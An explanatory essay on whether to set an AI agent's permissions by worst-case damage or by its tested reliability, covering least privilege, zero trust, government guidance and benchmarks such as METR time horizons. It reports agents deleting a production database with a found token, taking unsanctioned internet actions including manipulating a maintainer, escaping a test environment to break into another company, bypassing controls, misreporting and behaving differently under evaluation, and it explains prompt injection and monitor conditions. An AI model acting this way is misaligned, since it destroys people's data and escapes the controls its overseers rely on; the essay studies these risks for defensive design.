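# Setting an AI agent's permissions by the damage it could do rather than by how reliable it tests

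## What an AI agent is allowed to do, and two ways to decide it

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by using tools to take actions, such as running commands, editing records, sending messages or spending money. A chatbot without tools only produces text, and a person decides whether to act on it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes an agent as a language model that is given tools, credentials and an objective, and is left to choose its own actions.

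Whoever deploys an agent must decide how much it is allowed to do, and there are two broad ways to decide. One is to suppose that the agent goes wrong at the worst possible moment and estimate the damage. The other is to test the agent, monitor its work, and give it more freedom as good results accumulate. The two methods can lead to opposite decisions about the same agent, because an agent with a spotless test record may also hold a password that could erase a company's customer records.

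### Where permissions come from

A permission lets an agent take one action on one resource, such as reading a calendar or issuing a refund. All of the agent's permissions come from the software and accounts around the model, usually by several routes at once.

What an agent can do depends most on its credentials. A credential is a password, key or token (a string of characters that a service accepts as proof that the caller may act), and an agent that has one can do anything the service allows its holder to do. Developers also give the model a list of tools, which are functions it may call. If the list has a function for looking up an order but none for deleting one, the agent cannot delete orders unless it has another way to do so. Network and file access determine which machines and documents the agent can reach. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026)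 makes cloud platforms responsible for supplying isolated environments that restrict both. Developers can also cap quantities, such as money spent or actions per minute.

All of these settings can be coarse or fine. A payment tool with a $100 limit, for example, is a much narrower permission than the same tool with no limit. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) separates which tools the agent can see, whether the current step requires the tool, what goes into the call (the recipient, the file, the amount), how much data comes back, and how much of this access the agent may pass to a helper agent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) includes permissions as narrow as read-only access to particular rows of a table.

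In practice, people seldom use the fine-grained settings. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites one vendor's analysis of cloud accounts, which used only 1% of the permissions they held, and a study of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub, 99.8% of which had more access than they needed. Microsoft describes how agents end up with too much access. A team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because that is quick. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, so somebody grants it more write access than intended, and nobody goes back to remove the excess.

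### Permission, authority and autonomy

An agent's authority is everything it can cause by using its permissions together, including effects nobody intended to allow. Computer security has long distinguished authority from permission. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) uses "permission" for what a program may do to the things it can reach directly, and "authority" for all the effects it can cause, including through other programs.

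"Permission" and "authority" are close enough in ordinary English to confuse specialists. Nicol (2026) started a mailing-list argument by proposing in *Permity* to rename both, and the security researcher Alan Karp answered with the example of a web server. Only the administrator and the server have permission to read the file containing a site's home page. But the server shows the file's contents to every visitor who asks, so every visitor has the authority to see them. Someone who looked only at permissions would wrongly conclude that the file is a safe place for secrets.

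An accident in April 2026 shows the same gap, with worse damage. Crane describes it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. His company, PocketOS, makes software for car-rental firms. A coding agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when it hit a problem with a credential. It searched for another, found a token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete PocketOS's live customer database at its hosting company, Railway, in nine seconds. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could do anything else.

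Nobody at PocketOS had meant to let the agent delete a database. The agent could read files and run commands, and one of the files held a token that gave access to the whole account. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's side of the story, which differs on who was to blame. He writes that Railway did offer narrower tokens, though he concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make it obvious which one to pick. He agrees that this token had the broadest access Railway grants. Railway eventually recovered the data, and it now holds deletions for 48 hours so that customers can undo them.

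An agent can also have authority through other people's access. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) points to agents that cannot open sensitive data themselves but can approve someone else's request to open it. A review that checks permissions one at a time may well miss this.

Autonomy is how far the agent acts without a person approving each step, and it can vary independently of authority. A coding agent left running all night on a sealed-off machine with a throwaway copy of the code has a great deal of autonomy but hardly any authority. An agent with an administrator's login to a payment system has a great deal of authority but little autonomy if a person must approve every command, and protecting the money then depends mostly on that person's attention.

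An agent's autonomy can also change while its permissions stay the same. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a trading agent that normally places orders by itself. When markets become volatile, its operator might require a person to approve every order. The agent is still allowed to trade, but with much less autonomy.

### A support agent, with invented figures

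A hypothetical company has a support agent that handles 1,000 customer tasks a day. The agent may issue refunds of up to $100 each, and it can edit the customer database. Losing the database would cost the company $5 million. Having a person check a task costs $2, so checking every task would cost $2,000 a day. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

An agent is capable of handling refunds if it can work out whether a customer is due one and issue it, and a few good demonstrations can largely establish that. It is reliable if it does so every time, even with rude customers, with unreadable receipts and on the thousandth run. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) collects cases in which capable systems proved unreliable. In one, a Microsoft chatbot tried to persuade a user to leave his spouse, and Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations.

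Consequence is what happens when the agent gets a task wrong. Suppose one task in a thousand fails, or about one a day. If the failure is a mistaken refund, the company loses at most $100. If it is an edit that destroys the database, the company loses 50,000 times as much, even though the model and the failure rate are the same. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) notes that a string of text that is harmless in a sealed-off chatbot can be dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. The company can measure reliability and try to improve it, but it sets the agent's authority directly, and with it most of the consequence.

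"Failure" here covers any case in which the agent chooses a harmful action, whatever the reason. Deleting the database does the same damage whether the agent made a mistake, was deceived by an outsider, or was pursuing aims of its own. An outsider may deceive it by prompt injection, for instance, which means placing text in material the agent reads, such as a customer's complaint, that the agent wrongly treats as instructions.

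### The two rules

The assumed-failure rule limits an agent's authority so that the loss would be tolerable if the agent failed, however unlikely failure seems. The measured-reliability rule expands the agent's authority and autonomy as tests and its track record show that it rarely fails.

A manager who follows the measured-reliability rule might have every task checked at first, then one in ten after three months without a bad edit, and none after a year. A manager who follows the assumed-failure rule looks first at the worst-case loss, which is the greatest loss the agent could cause before somebody stops it, minus whatever the company can restore. If losing the database would cost $5 million and the company could not survive that, she does not give the agent the power to cause that loss, even after three months without a bad edit. But she might let a barely tested agent issue some small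 refunds unchecked from the first day, so the assumed-failure rule is not always the stricter of the two.

People already follow the measured-reliability rule without naming it. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that users became significantly less willing to grant an agent permissions after it made a mistake. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes automating this reaction by cancelling an agent's credentials if its reputation score suddenly drops.

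Shajari works the idea out in much more detail. Evidence about the agent supports claims about how it will behave, and those claims determine its current authority, which can shrink as well as grow. For example, if new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit while an approved order waits in a queue, the system should reject the order at the last step because the approval is out of date. Shajari also sets a fixed ceiling on the agent's authority, which the person or organisation in charge declares beforehand and which no amount of good evidence can raise. The measured-reliability rule can govern the agent's permissions below that ceiling, but the dispute is over how to choose the ceiling itself.

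Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, argues that good scores should not authorise any action. Low confidence in an agent may reduce its autonomy, but high confidence never excuses it from an independent check, and one failed check blocks the action regardless of the other results. Zabolotnii compared this approach with a rule that adds up risk signals and allows an action if the total is low enough, using constructed cases in which a coding agent proposes to write a file. The additive rule let through 56 of the 63 actions it should have blocked, although it matched the strict checks on every case after its settings were retuned in hindsight. On a fresh set of cases, written blind by another vendor's model, the strict checks themselves let through 35 of 79 planted faults, which nobody had built a detector for. Any scheme that judges actions one by one has this weakness, which is a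 reason to consider how much damage an action could do if the checks miss it.

Something close to the assumed-failure rule now has official backing. On 1 May 2026 CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, and five partner agencies released the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The agencies tell organisations to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency, in a passage that TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, quotes as the lead directive. This advice holds only until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, whereas the assumed-failure rule as stated above has no time limit.

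### Two older ideas: least privilege and assumed breach

The assumed-failure rule comes from two earlier ideas in computer security. The older is least privilege, the principle that every program and every user should have only the privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder stated it in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, and their main reason was that it "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error".

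Miller and Shapiro complain that it is unclear whether the principle means least permission or least authority, and they show why the difference matters with two Unix commands that produce the same copy of a file. With `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the copying program receives two file names as plain text, and to find those files it needs access to everything the user can read and write. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's command shell opens the two files first and passes only those to the program, which needs no other access. An agent with a general login, like the first program, has access to much more than its task requires.

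Least privilege and the assumed-failure rule share a purpose, but least privilege limits permissions to what the task needs, while the assumed-failure rule limits them by the damage a failure could do. The support agent needs to edit the database to correct customers' addresses, so least privilege allows that permission. The assumed-failure rule forbids it if it exposes the company to a $5 million loss it cannot bear. If the agent can also read the company's published price list, which its job never requires, that access violates least privilege. The assumed-failure rule allows it, since nobody loses anything if the agent misuses it.

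The second ancestor is the practice of assuming that a breach has already happened. Companies long defended the edge of their networks and trusted whatever was inside, so an intruder who got in could move about freely. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) traces the reaction against this through the Jericho Forum, which publicised the problem in 2004, to John Kindervag, the analyst who coined the term "zero trust". The US National Security Agency's *Embracing a Zero Trust Security Model* (2021) tells defenders to operate as if an adversary were already present, to refuse access by default, and to be ready for rapid damage control and recovery.

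Zero trust is closer to the assumed-failure rule, since it assumes that something has already gone wrong. But it still gives access to whoever needs it and can prove who they are. It would refuse an unknown laptop that asked an internal server for the public price list, although the company would lose nothing by answering. A failing agent, however, will often have valid credentials. Abdelwahab notes that the request that deleted PocketOS's database was authenticated. The support agent would pass too. It has a known identity, runs on a known machine and needs to edit the database for its work, so a zero-trust system could approve each of its edits while the $5 million stayed at risk.

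## The argument for assuming failure, and who accepts it

Suppose the support agent goes three months without a bad edit and passes every check on its identity. A manager who still refuses it any access that could destroy the customer database needs a reason, because the refusal makes work for her staff and the agent has done nothing wrong. Her reason is an argument with four premises:

1. Agents fail in ways their testers did not foresee.
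2. Nobody can establish in advance how likely the worst failures are.
3. Limits that do not depend on the agent's judgement can bound the damage.
4. Those limits are worth what they cost.

Testers don't foresee every failure, so developers can't fix them all before release. The manager can't calculate her expected loss as an insurer would, because nobody can tell her the probability of a failure. But she knows roughly how much she could lose, and she can change that amount because she decides which credentials the agent holds. If a limit costs her less than the possible loss it removes, she should impose it. She therefore sets the agent's authority by its worst-case loss, regardless of its good record.

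The premise about damage can be true of one permission, such as editing the database, and false of another, such as reading the public price list. The argument therefore doesn't support restricting all of an agent's permissions.

### The evidence for each premise, and the critics

Agents surprise even specialist testers. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes a cybersecurity challenge that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. These included trying to contribute malicious code to a public open-source project and running a campaign to manipulate a maintainer into giving approval. The test environment already let the agents do more than the testers intended, so they did not have to break out of it.

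Agents can also go wrong without an attacker or a hacking task. *RATION* (2026) uses scenarios from Agent Meltdowns, a benchmark by Jha and colleagues, in which a routine fault triggers the problem, such as a website turning away an agent that has sent too many requests. The unsafe behaviour in the benchmark includes bypassing security controls and giving misleading reports.

Almost nobody denies outright that agents fail in unforeseen ways. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* comes closest, arguing that systematic testing would have detected the failures in its case studies. That may be true, but designing a test for a failure is much easier once the failure has been reported.

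People disagree more over whether anyone can establish how likely the worst failures are. The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies write that current security tests capture only part of real conditions, that small changes of wording can alter the results, and that this makes reliable validation "nearly impossible". They also warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, object that skill is the wrong kind of evidence. Fluency in a programming language does not show that an agent would resist a prompt injection, and the agent often produces the test results that would earn it more authority.

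Josh Woodruff takes the other side in the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026). He would promote agents from "Intern" to "Principal". The last promotion requires accuracy above 99%, eight weeks without a critical incident, attack testing, and a risk committee's approval. But the support agent could get almost ten tasks wrong a day and still meet the accuracy requirement, and a mistaken refund would count the same as a lost database.

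A critic might reply that a rough estimate of the risk is enough, and *RATION* tries to base access control on quantified risk. In the support agent's case, if the person doing the $2 check never misses a disaster, checking saves money on average once the chance of losing the $5 million database exceeds one in 2.5 million per task. The manager therefore only needs to know whether the chance is above or below that figure. But three months' work is about 90,000 tasks, and she would probably see a clean record whether the true chance were one in a million or one in ten million.

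Security engineers generally accept that limits outside an agent can bound the damage it does. Ryland, Goodman and MacDermid give the usual reasoning in *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, a post from Amazon Web Services. They note that developers can instruct a model to respect a boundary, but a prompt injection can override the instruction. They want every call to a tool or database to pass through a "security box" around the agent, made of ordinary software with fixed rules. An attacker who manipulates the model, they argue, still cannot get past the box.

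An incident at OpenAI, described in advice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) dated 24 July, shows how such a box can fail. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards to measure how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. To obtain the benchmark's solution, the models got out of the test environment, partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in third-party software that OpenAI hosted. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that AI researchers use to share their work. A support agent is not instructed to hack anything, but any limit on it can still fail if the software that enforces the limit has a flaw.

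Zhang and Zhang prove that an agent cannot exceed the limit its user set if four conditions hold: a monitor observes every action that matters, no action does more than the monitor predicts, helper agents never receive more authority than the agent that created them, and the agent cannot tamper with the monitor. The proof is short, but making a real system meet all four conditions is difficult. A critic who doubts that anyone can do so should conclude that some agents are too dangerous to deploy at all, not that they should have more authority.

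Companies reject the premise about cost most often, usually by what they do. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, while only 49% can audit every action an agent takes. Oso, which sells authorisation software, offers an explanation in *The CAP Theorem for Agents*. Teams want an agent to be capable, work by itself and have tightly restricted permissions, but in practice they get two of the three. Oso concedes that this is a way of thinking about the problem, not a proof.

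Some limits also become less effective over time. Ryland and his co-authors warn that if people must approve everything, they start to approve by reflex, and the company then spends effort on a check that no longer protects it. This is a good objection to requiring approval for routine work, but a much weaker one to removing a permission, which somebody does only once. If the support agent never needs to delete a database, removing its permission to do so has almost no downside.

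### Three versions of the rule

People who accept the argument disagree about how far to take it. In the *pure version*, the agent's authority depends only on the worst-case loss, however good or bad the agent's record is. The *irreversible-loss version* assumes failure only where nobody could undo the damage, and bases authority on the agent's record everywhere else. In the *fixed-ceiling version*, the worst-case loss sets an upper limit on the agent's authority, and how much it has below that limit depends on its reliability.

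Suppose, again with invented figures, that the company can stand to lose $10,000 in a day and would notice a malfunction within a day. The existing limit of $100 per refund is not enough, because an agent that wrongly paid the maximum on all 1,000 of its daily tasks would cost the company $100,000. The manager allots $5,000 of the tolerable loss to refunds, which the company can rarely get back, and the other $5,000 to address changes. Staff can restore the old addresses from a log, but each wrong change may first send a $20 parcel to the wrong place, so $5,000 covers 250 changes.

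| Permission | Pure version | Irreversible-loss version | Fixed-ceiling version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | $5,000 a day from the first day, never more | $5,000 a day from the first day, never more | $500 a day at first; a good record can raise it to $5,000 |
| Address changes | 250 a day without checks from the first day, never more | A person checks each one at first; a good record can remove the checks, with no daily limit | A person checks each one at first; a good record can free up to 250 a day from checks |
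| Deleting the database | Never | Never, unless a backup beyond the agent's reach makes it reversible; then a good record could earn it | Never |

The pure version gives a new agent the most freedom, allowing it to pay out $5,000 on its first day. The fixed-ceiling version starts with a lower limit and eventually raises it to the same amount.

The irreversible-loss version eventually gives the agent the most freedom, and this is its weakness, because a change to the data can be reversible and still cost the business money. Staff can correct ten thousand wrong addresses, but they cannot recall the parcels. They can restore a database from a backup, but the company may be unable to trade while they do so and may lose a good deal of money.

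### Who argues for which version

Several sources make the argument in its pure form. Oso tells companies to ask what maximum damage a single wrong tool call could do, rather than "Will it usually behave?" AWS tells customers of its access-control service to assume that an agent will do anything its credentials allow. Saar (2026), in *AI Agent Security*, also bases limits on the damage an agent could cause. *Blast Radius Is the Permission Model* (2026), a post on the engineering blog tianpan.co, cites a case from July 2025 in which a coding agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives during a freeze on changes. The agent's credentials authorised every destructive command it ran.

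It is hard to find anyone who holds the pure version consistently. For example, on 5 May 2026 the blog tianpan.co published both *Agent Blast Radius* and *The Read-Only Ratchet*. The first says engineers should establish, before deployment, the worst an agent could do "if it reasons incorrectly". The second recommends giving an agent write permissions once it has shown that it is reliable. The two posts are compatible only if the worst case sets a limit on the agent's permissions and reliability can expand them only within that limit, which is the fixed-ceiling version.

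Zeltser's *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (2026), a planning table for security teams, is closer to the irreversible-loss version of the argument. He sets an agent's autonomy separately for each kind of action, according to the cost of a mistake and whether anyone can undo it, and expands it as the agent earns trust. His example is an agent that removes phishing emails. He considers it safe to let the agent read every mailbox, but one wrong deletion can permanently destroy a legitimate message. However, reading is safe only while the agent has no way to send out what it reads. Zhang and Zhang point out that a tool for reading files and a tool for using the network may each look harmless but together make a leak possible. Since nobody can undo a leak, classifying permissions one at a time as reversible or irreversible would miss this risk.

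Zhang and Zhang give the fullest defence of a fixed ceiling. The user sets a ceiling B, the set of effects the agent may ever have. At each moment the system proposes some authority on the basis of the latest evidence, and the agent receives only the part that lies inside B:

active authority = proposed authority ∩ B

Evidence affects only the proposal. If an attacker fakes every test result, the agent's authority rises no higher than B, which the user has already accepted. The tests beneath the ceiling can therefore be fairly crude, because the company's survival does not depend on them. But if good results can also raise the ceiling, and the agent can produce those results itself, even a new agent on the lowest level is only as safe as the highest level it could reach. A tighter guarantee requires something the agent cannot supply, such as an outside audit or a new human signature.

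An advocate of the pure version could argue that if self-produced evidence adds no protection against an attacker, the company might as well skip the testing and grant everything up to the ceiling on the first day. Zhang and Zhang answer that starting with fewer permissions still reduces the harm from honest mistakes. This seems right, and most of the support agent's errors will presumably be honest ones. They also admit that their theory does not determine where to put the ceiling. Raising it to avoid interrupting useful work reduces the protection it gives.

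Ryland and his co-authors reach the same conclusion, even though they make the best case for giving an agent more autonomy based on its track record. They argue that a company should record what the agent recommended, what the human decided and what then happened. If the agent and the human agree for long enough on one type of operation, the human's approval adds little, and the company can move to reviewing that operation afterwards. The reviewers then have more attention for decisions that need it. But Ryland and his co-authors still expect some boundaries to be permanent, because crossing them would have unacceptable consequences however well the agent had performed.

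Other defenders of earned autonomy put more weight on an agent's track record. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computing jobs, requires a person to approve every submission until evidence shows that the agent can manage without correction. *Soei* (2026) would let coding agents gain autonomy by meeting set scores and lose it automatically when their scores fall. Woodruff compares agents to employees, who earn responsibility by showing competence, but he does not assume that good agents stop failing, and he requires a kill switch and limits on each transaction.

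The comparison between agents and employees is weaker than it looks. Shajari observes that companies can trust staff with dangerous access partly because staff have professional obligations, risk their careers and legal penalties if they misbehave, and may refuse an instruction that seems wrong. An agent with an equally good record has none of these reasons to behave well in a situation its record does not cover.

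### The six agencies and the word "until"

The joint guidance of May 2026 carries more official weight than any of these proposals because agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom back it. The agencies tell organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. In their example, a procurement agent has wide access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises one minor tool connected to the agent gains all of that access, and can rewrite contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert.

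They want a person to approve actions where an error would do serious damage, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records, and they want the operator, never the agent, to decide which actions those are. They also ask for ways to roll back what an agent has done. But they tell organisations to classify an agent's actions by likelihood as well as impact and reversibility, so organisations still need some basis for estimating likelihood.

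The agencies consider reliable validation nearly impossible at present, yet they recommend "continuous evaluation" to decide when to give an agent more scope and when to take access away. These positions are difficult to reconcile. The advice makes sense if the steps are small and the tasks low-risk, so that a misleading test does little harm, but not for deciding which agents may delete the customer database.

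The agencies tell organisations to assume unexpected behaviour only "until" practices and tests mature. They do not define maturity, so each organisation will have to judge when that point has been reached, and a team eager to deploy may well judge too early. The advice on minimum privilege and human approval has no such time limit.

Better evaluation would weaken only the premise that nobody knows how likely the worst failures are. Suppose tests improved until the manager knew that the chance of losing the database was one in ten million per task. A $2 check on every task would no longer be worthwhile, because each check would prevent an average loss of only 50 cents. But at 365,000 tasks a year, the company would still face about a 3.6% chance each year of a loss it could not survive. She should still remove a permission the agent hardly needs if that would prevent such a loss. The word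 "until" is therefore a fair description of the rule for smaller losses, but the rule is permanent for losses on this scale.

The Australian agency's July advice, though prompted by a break-out, moves further towards basing permissions on measured reliability. It recommends starting with lower-risk uses "before expanding autonomy, privileges and operational scope", and increasing autonomy only as confidence and assurance measures mature. Because this expansion includes privileges, an agent's authority may grow along with its freedom from supervision. The agency still wants minimum permissions and human approval for high-impact actions, and warns organisations not to assume that agents will always behave as intended. But it sets no limit on the authority an agent can eventually receive. A company could follow this advice and eventually allow the support agent to delete the database, with a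 person's approval as the only safeguard against a $5 million loss.

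## What reliability tests of agents measure and what they miss

A company that plans to expand its agent's authority as confidence grows usually gets that confidence from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a method for marking the results. Most benchmarks give one figure, the share of tasks the agent completed on a single attempt. If that figure is 95%, the manager of the support agent can't tell whether the agent always fails on the same 5% of tasks, which she could send to a person, or on a different 5% each day. She also can't tell whether the failures are clumsy emails or deleted records.

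### Fifteen models, five attempts at every task

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by six researchers at Princeton University, tries to measure what the single figure leaves out. The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where the agent changes and cancels bookings and issues refunds. Earlier researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used only the other 26.

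Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers also reworded each task in five ways without changing its meaning, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and altered details such as date formats and field names. Each agent rated its own confidence when it finished, and a separate language model searched the records for broken rules. The team calculated twelve measures from all this, in four groups:

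| Dimension | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives failing tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate (calibration), whether it is higher for successes than for failures (discrimination), and a combined score for both |
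| Safety | How often the agent keeps to the rules, and how serious the violations are when it does not |

The measure of consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. An agent scores 1 if it succeeds five times out of five or fails five times out of five, because the researchers want to separate consistency from accuracy. An agent that succeeds three times out of five scores only 0.04. The conference version of the study corrects how an earlier preprint stated this calculation, so the preprint's consistency figures may be wrong.

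Accuracy rose over the 24 months of releases, but overall reliability improved only slightly. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, whose tasks are more open-ended.

Consistency stayed low in every model. Agents often failed at a task they had solved on another attempt, even though the researchers had turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' output wherever the provider allowed it. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a problem and does not always use the same one.

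In the robustness tests, most agents coped well when a tool broke but, oddly, many did worse when someone just reworded the request. This is a problem for a support agent, because a company can repair its tools but can't control how customers phrase their complaints.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. However, an agent that is 70% confident about every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence doesn't help a manager decide which tasks to check. The manager needs discrimination, meaning that the agent is more confident on tasks it gets right than on tasks it gets wrong. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models.

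The newest models broke far fewer rules than earlier ones, and serious violations were rare. The most common kind in every model was a wrong charge or refund, and handling charges and refunds is the support agent's main job.

The study used only two benchmarks, each with a single version of the software around the model, which is a narrow base for claims about agents in general. The newest models it tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors. The most important gap for anyone setting permissions is that the researchers chose not to test attacks. Their results are evidence of how an agent handles a badly worded complaint, but not of how it handles one that contains a prompt injection.

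### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

There are two common ways to score repeated attempts, and they can make the same agent look superb or mediocre. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If every attempt has the same independent probability p of success, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 99.999% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts (pass@5) and a 59% chance of succeeding in all five (pass^5). Pass@k makes sense when somebody can throw the failures away, as with code that has to pass automatic tests. A support agent gets one attempt at each refund, and the money is gone before anybody can discard a mistake.

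Princeton's *Key Findings*, a summary of the project's results, reports a substantial gap between the two measures in all the models. The gap is informative because it disappears if an agent always fails on the same tasks. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks and always fails on the tenth scores 90% on both measures, and its developers know where to look for the problem.

With a failure rate of one in a thousand, the support agent would get through a day's 1,000 tasks without a failure on only about 37% of days (0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37). Neither pass@k nor pass^k measures how much damage those failures do.

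### Time horizons and the step from 80% to 99.9%

The best-known measure of agents' progress is the time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has skilled people do a set of tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to each model's results, showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the curve predicts success half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts success 80% of the time. People often misread these horizons as the time an agent can safely work alone.

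A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR figures that tdo (2025) posted in *tdko's Shortform*.

Horizons have since grown so much that METR has trouble measuring them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. By May METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. It added much longer tasks in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

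METR does not publish a 99% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. If one task in a hundred has a wrong answer key, even a perfect agent scores 99%. Almost half of τ-bench's airline tasks had errors.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has proposed a simple model that fills the gap. Suppose an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, as measured in human working time. Its chance of success then halves with each additional stretch of a fixed length, like the amount of a radioactive substance:

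chance of success = 0.5^(task length ÷ 50% horizon)

The model predicts every other horizon from the 50% horizon alone. The 80% horizon should be about a third of it, the 99% horizon about one seventieth, and the 99.9% horizon about one seven-hundredth. The table applies these ratios to GPT-5 and compares the results with those from the type of curve METR uses, drawn through GPT-5's two published horizons and extended to higher success rates.

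| Success rate | Constant failure rate | METR-type curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 99% | 2 minutes | 30 seconds |
| 99.9% | 12 seconds | 2 seconds |

The bottom two rows extrapolate far beyond the data, so their exact numbers are unreliable. Still, at the hypothetical support agent's failure rate, both methods reduce a horizon of hours to seconds. For Claude Opus 4.6, which has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the constant-rate model gives a 99.9% horizon of about one minute.

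Later data fit the model only loosely. The model predicted an 80% horizon for GPT-5 that was nearly twice the measured one. It also makes an agent's chance of success depend only on the task's length. An agent should therefore succeed half the time on a task at its 50% horizon, and should succeed on all six of METR's usual attempts at about one in 64 such tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

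Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found another departure from a constant failure rate. Among tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the systems, whereas a constant failure rate would give a 30-minute task about ten times the risk of a 3-minute one.

The same pattern appears in agents' real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents affect the company's research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents at OpenAI completed 46% of tasks of two to four hours without human help in October. Doubling a task's length should square the chance of success, giving 21% for tasks of four to eight hours, but the agents completed 35%.

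The model seems to be wrong because some tasks are much riskier than others of the same length. The long tasks that agents complete are disproportionately the less risky ones, so success rates fall more slowly with task length than the model predicts. But some short tasks are risky, and the success rates it predicts for those are too high. So keeping tasks short probably isn't enough to get very high reliability.

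Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. His comparison implies an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes for research tasks inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. For the same models, estimates derived from METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times higher than the companies' figures. Part of this gap may come from definitions. A person may step in for reasons other than an agent's mistake, and critics told Naam that some tasks may have been impossible. But even a much smaller gap, of a few times, would matter to a manager deciding how long to leave an agent unchecked.

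Time horizons are also imprecise. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a plausible systematic error in the human task times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the rate of growth would hardly change. Time horizons are therefore much better evidence that agents are improving than that a particular agent is ready for a particular permission.

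### A safety score that is also an average

Success rates and time horizons count failures without weighing them. The Princeton team's safety score does weigh them:

safety = 1 − (chance of a violation × average severity of a violation)

The language model that judges the records grades each violation as low, medium or high severity, which count as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. An agent that breaks a rule in 4% of tasks, always at low severity, scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99. An agent that breaks a rule in 1% of tasks, always at high severity, gets the same score, since 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99.

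The company with the support agent would not consider the two agents equal. If the first agent's violations are mistaken refunds of up to $100, the 40 it makes in a day of 1,000 tasks cost the company at most $4,000. If the second agent's violations destroy the customer database, it would probably cause a $5 million loss within its first few hundred tasks.

Part of the problem is the severity scale, which counts a high-severity violation only four times as much as a low one, although the database is worth 50,000 times as much as a refund. Replacing the grades with dollars would separate these two agents. But a one-in-a-million chance of losing $5 million and a 5% chance of losing $100 both cost an average of $5 per task, even though only the $5 million loss can close the company.

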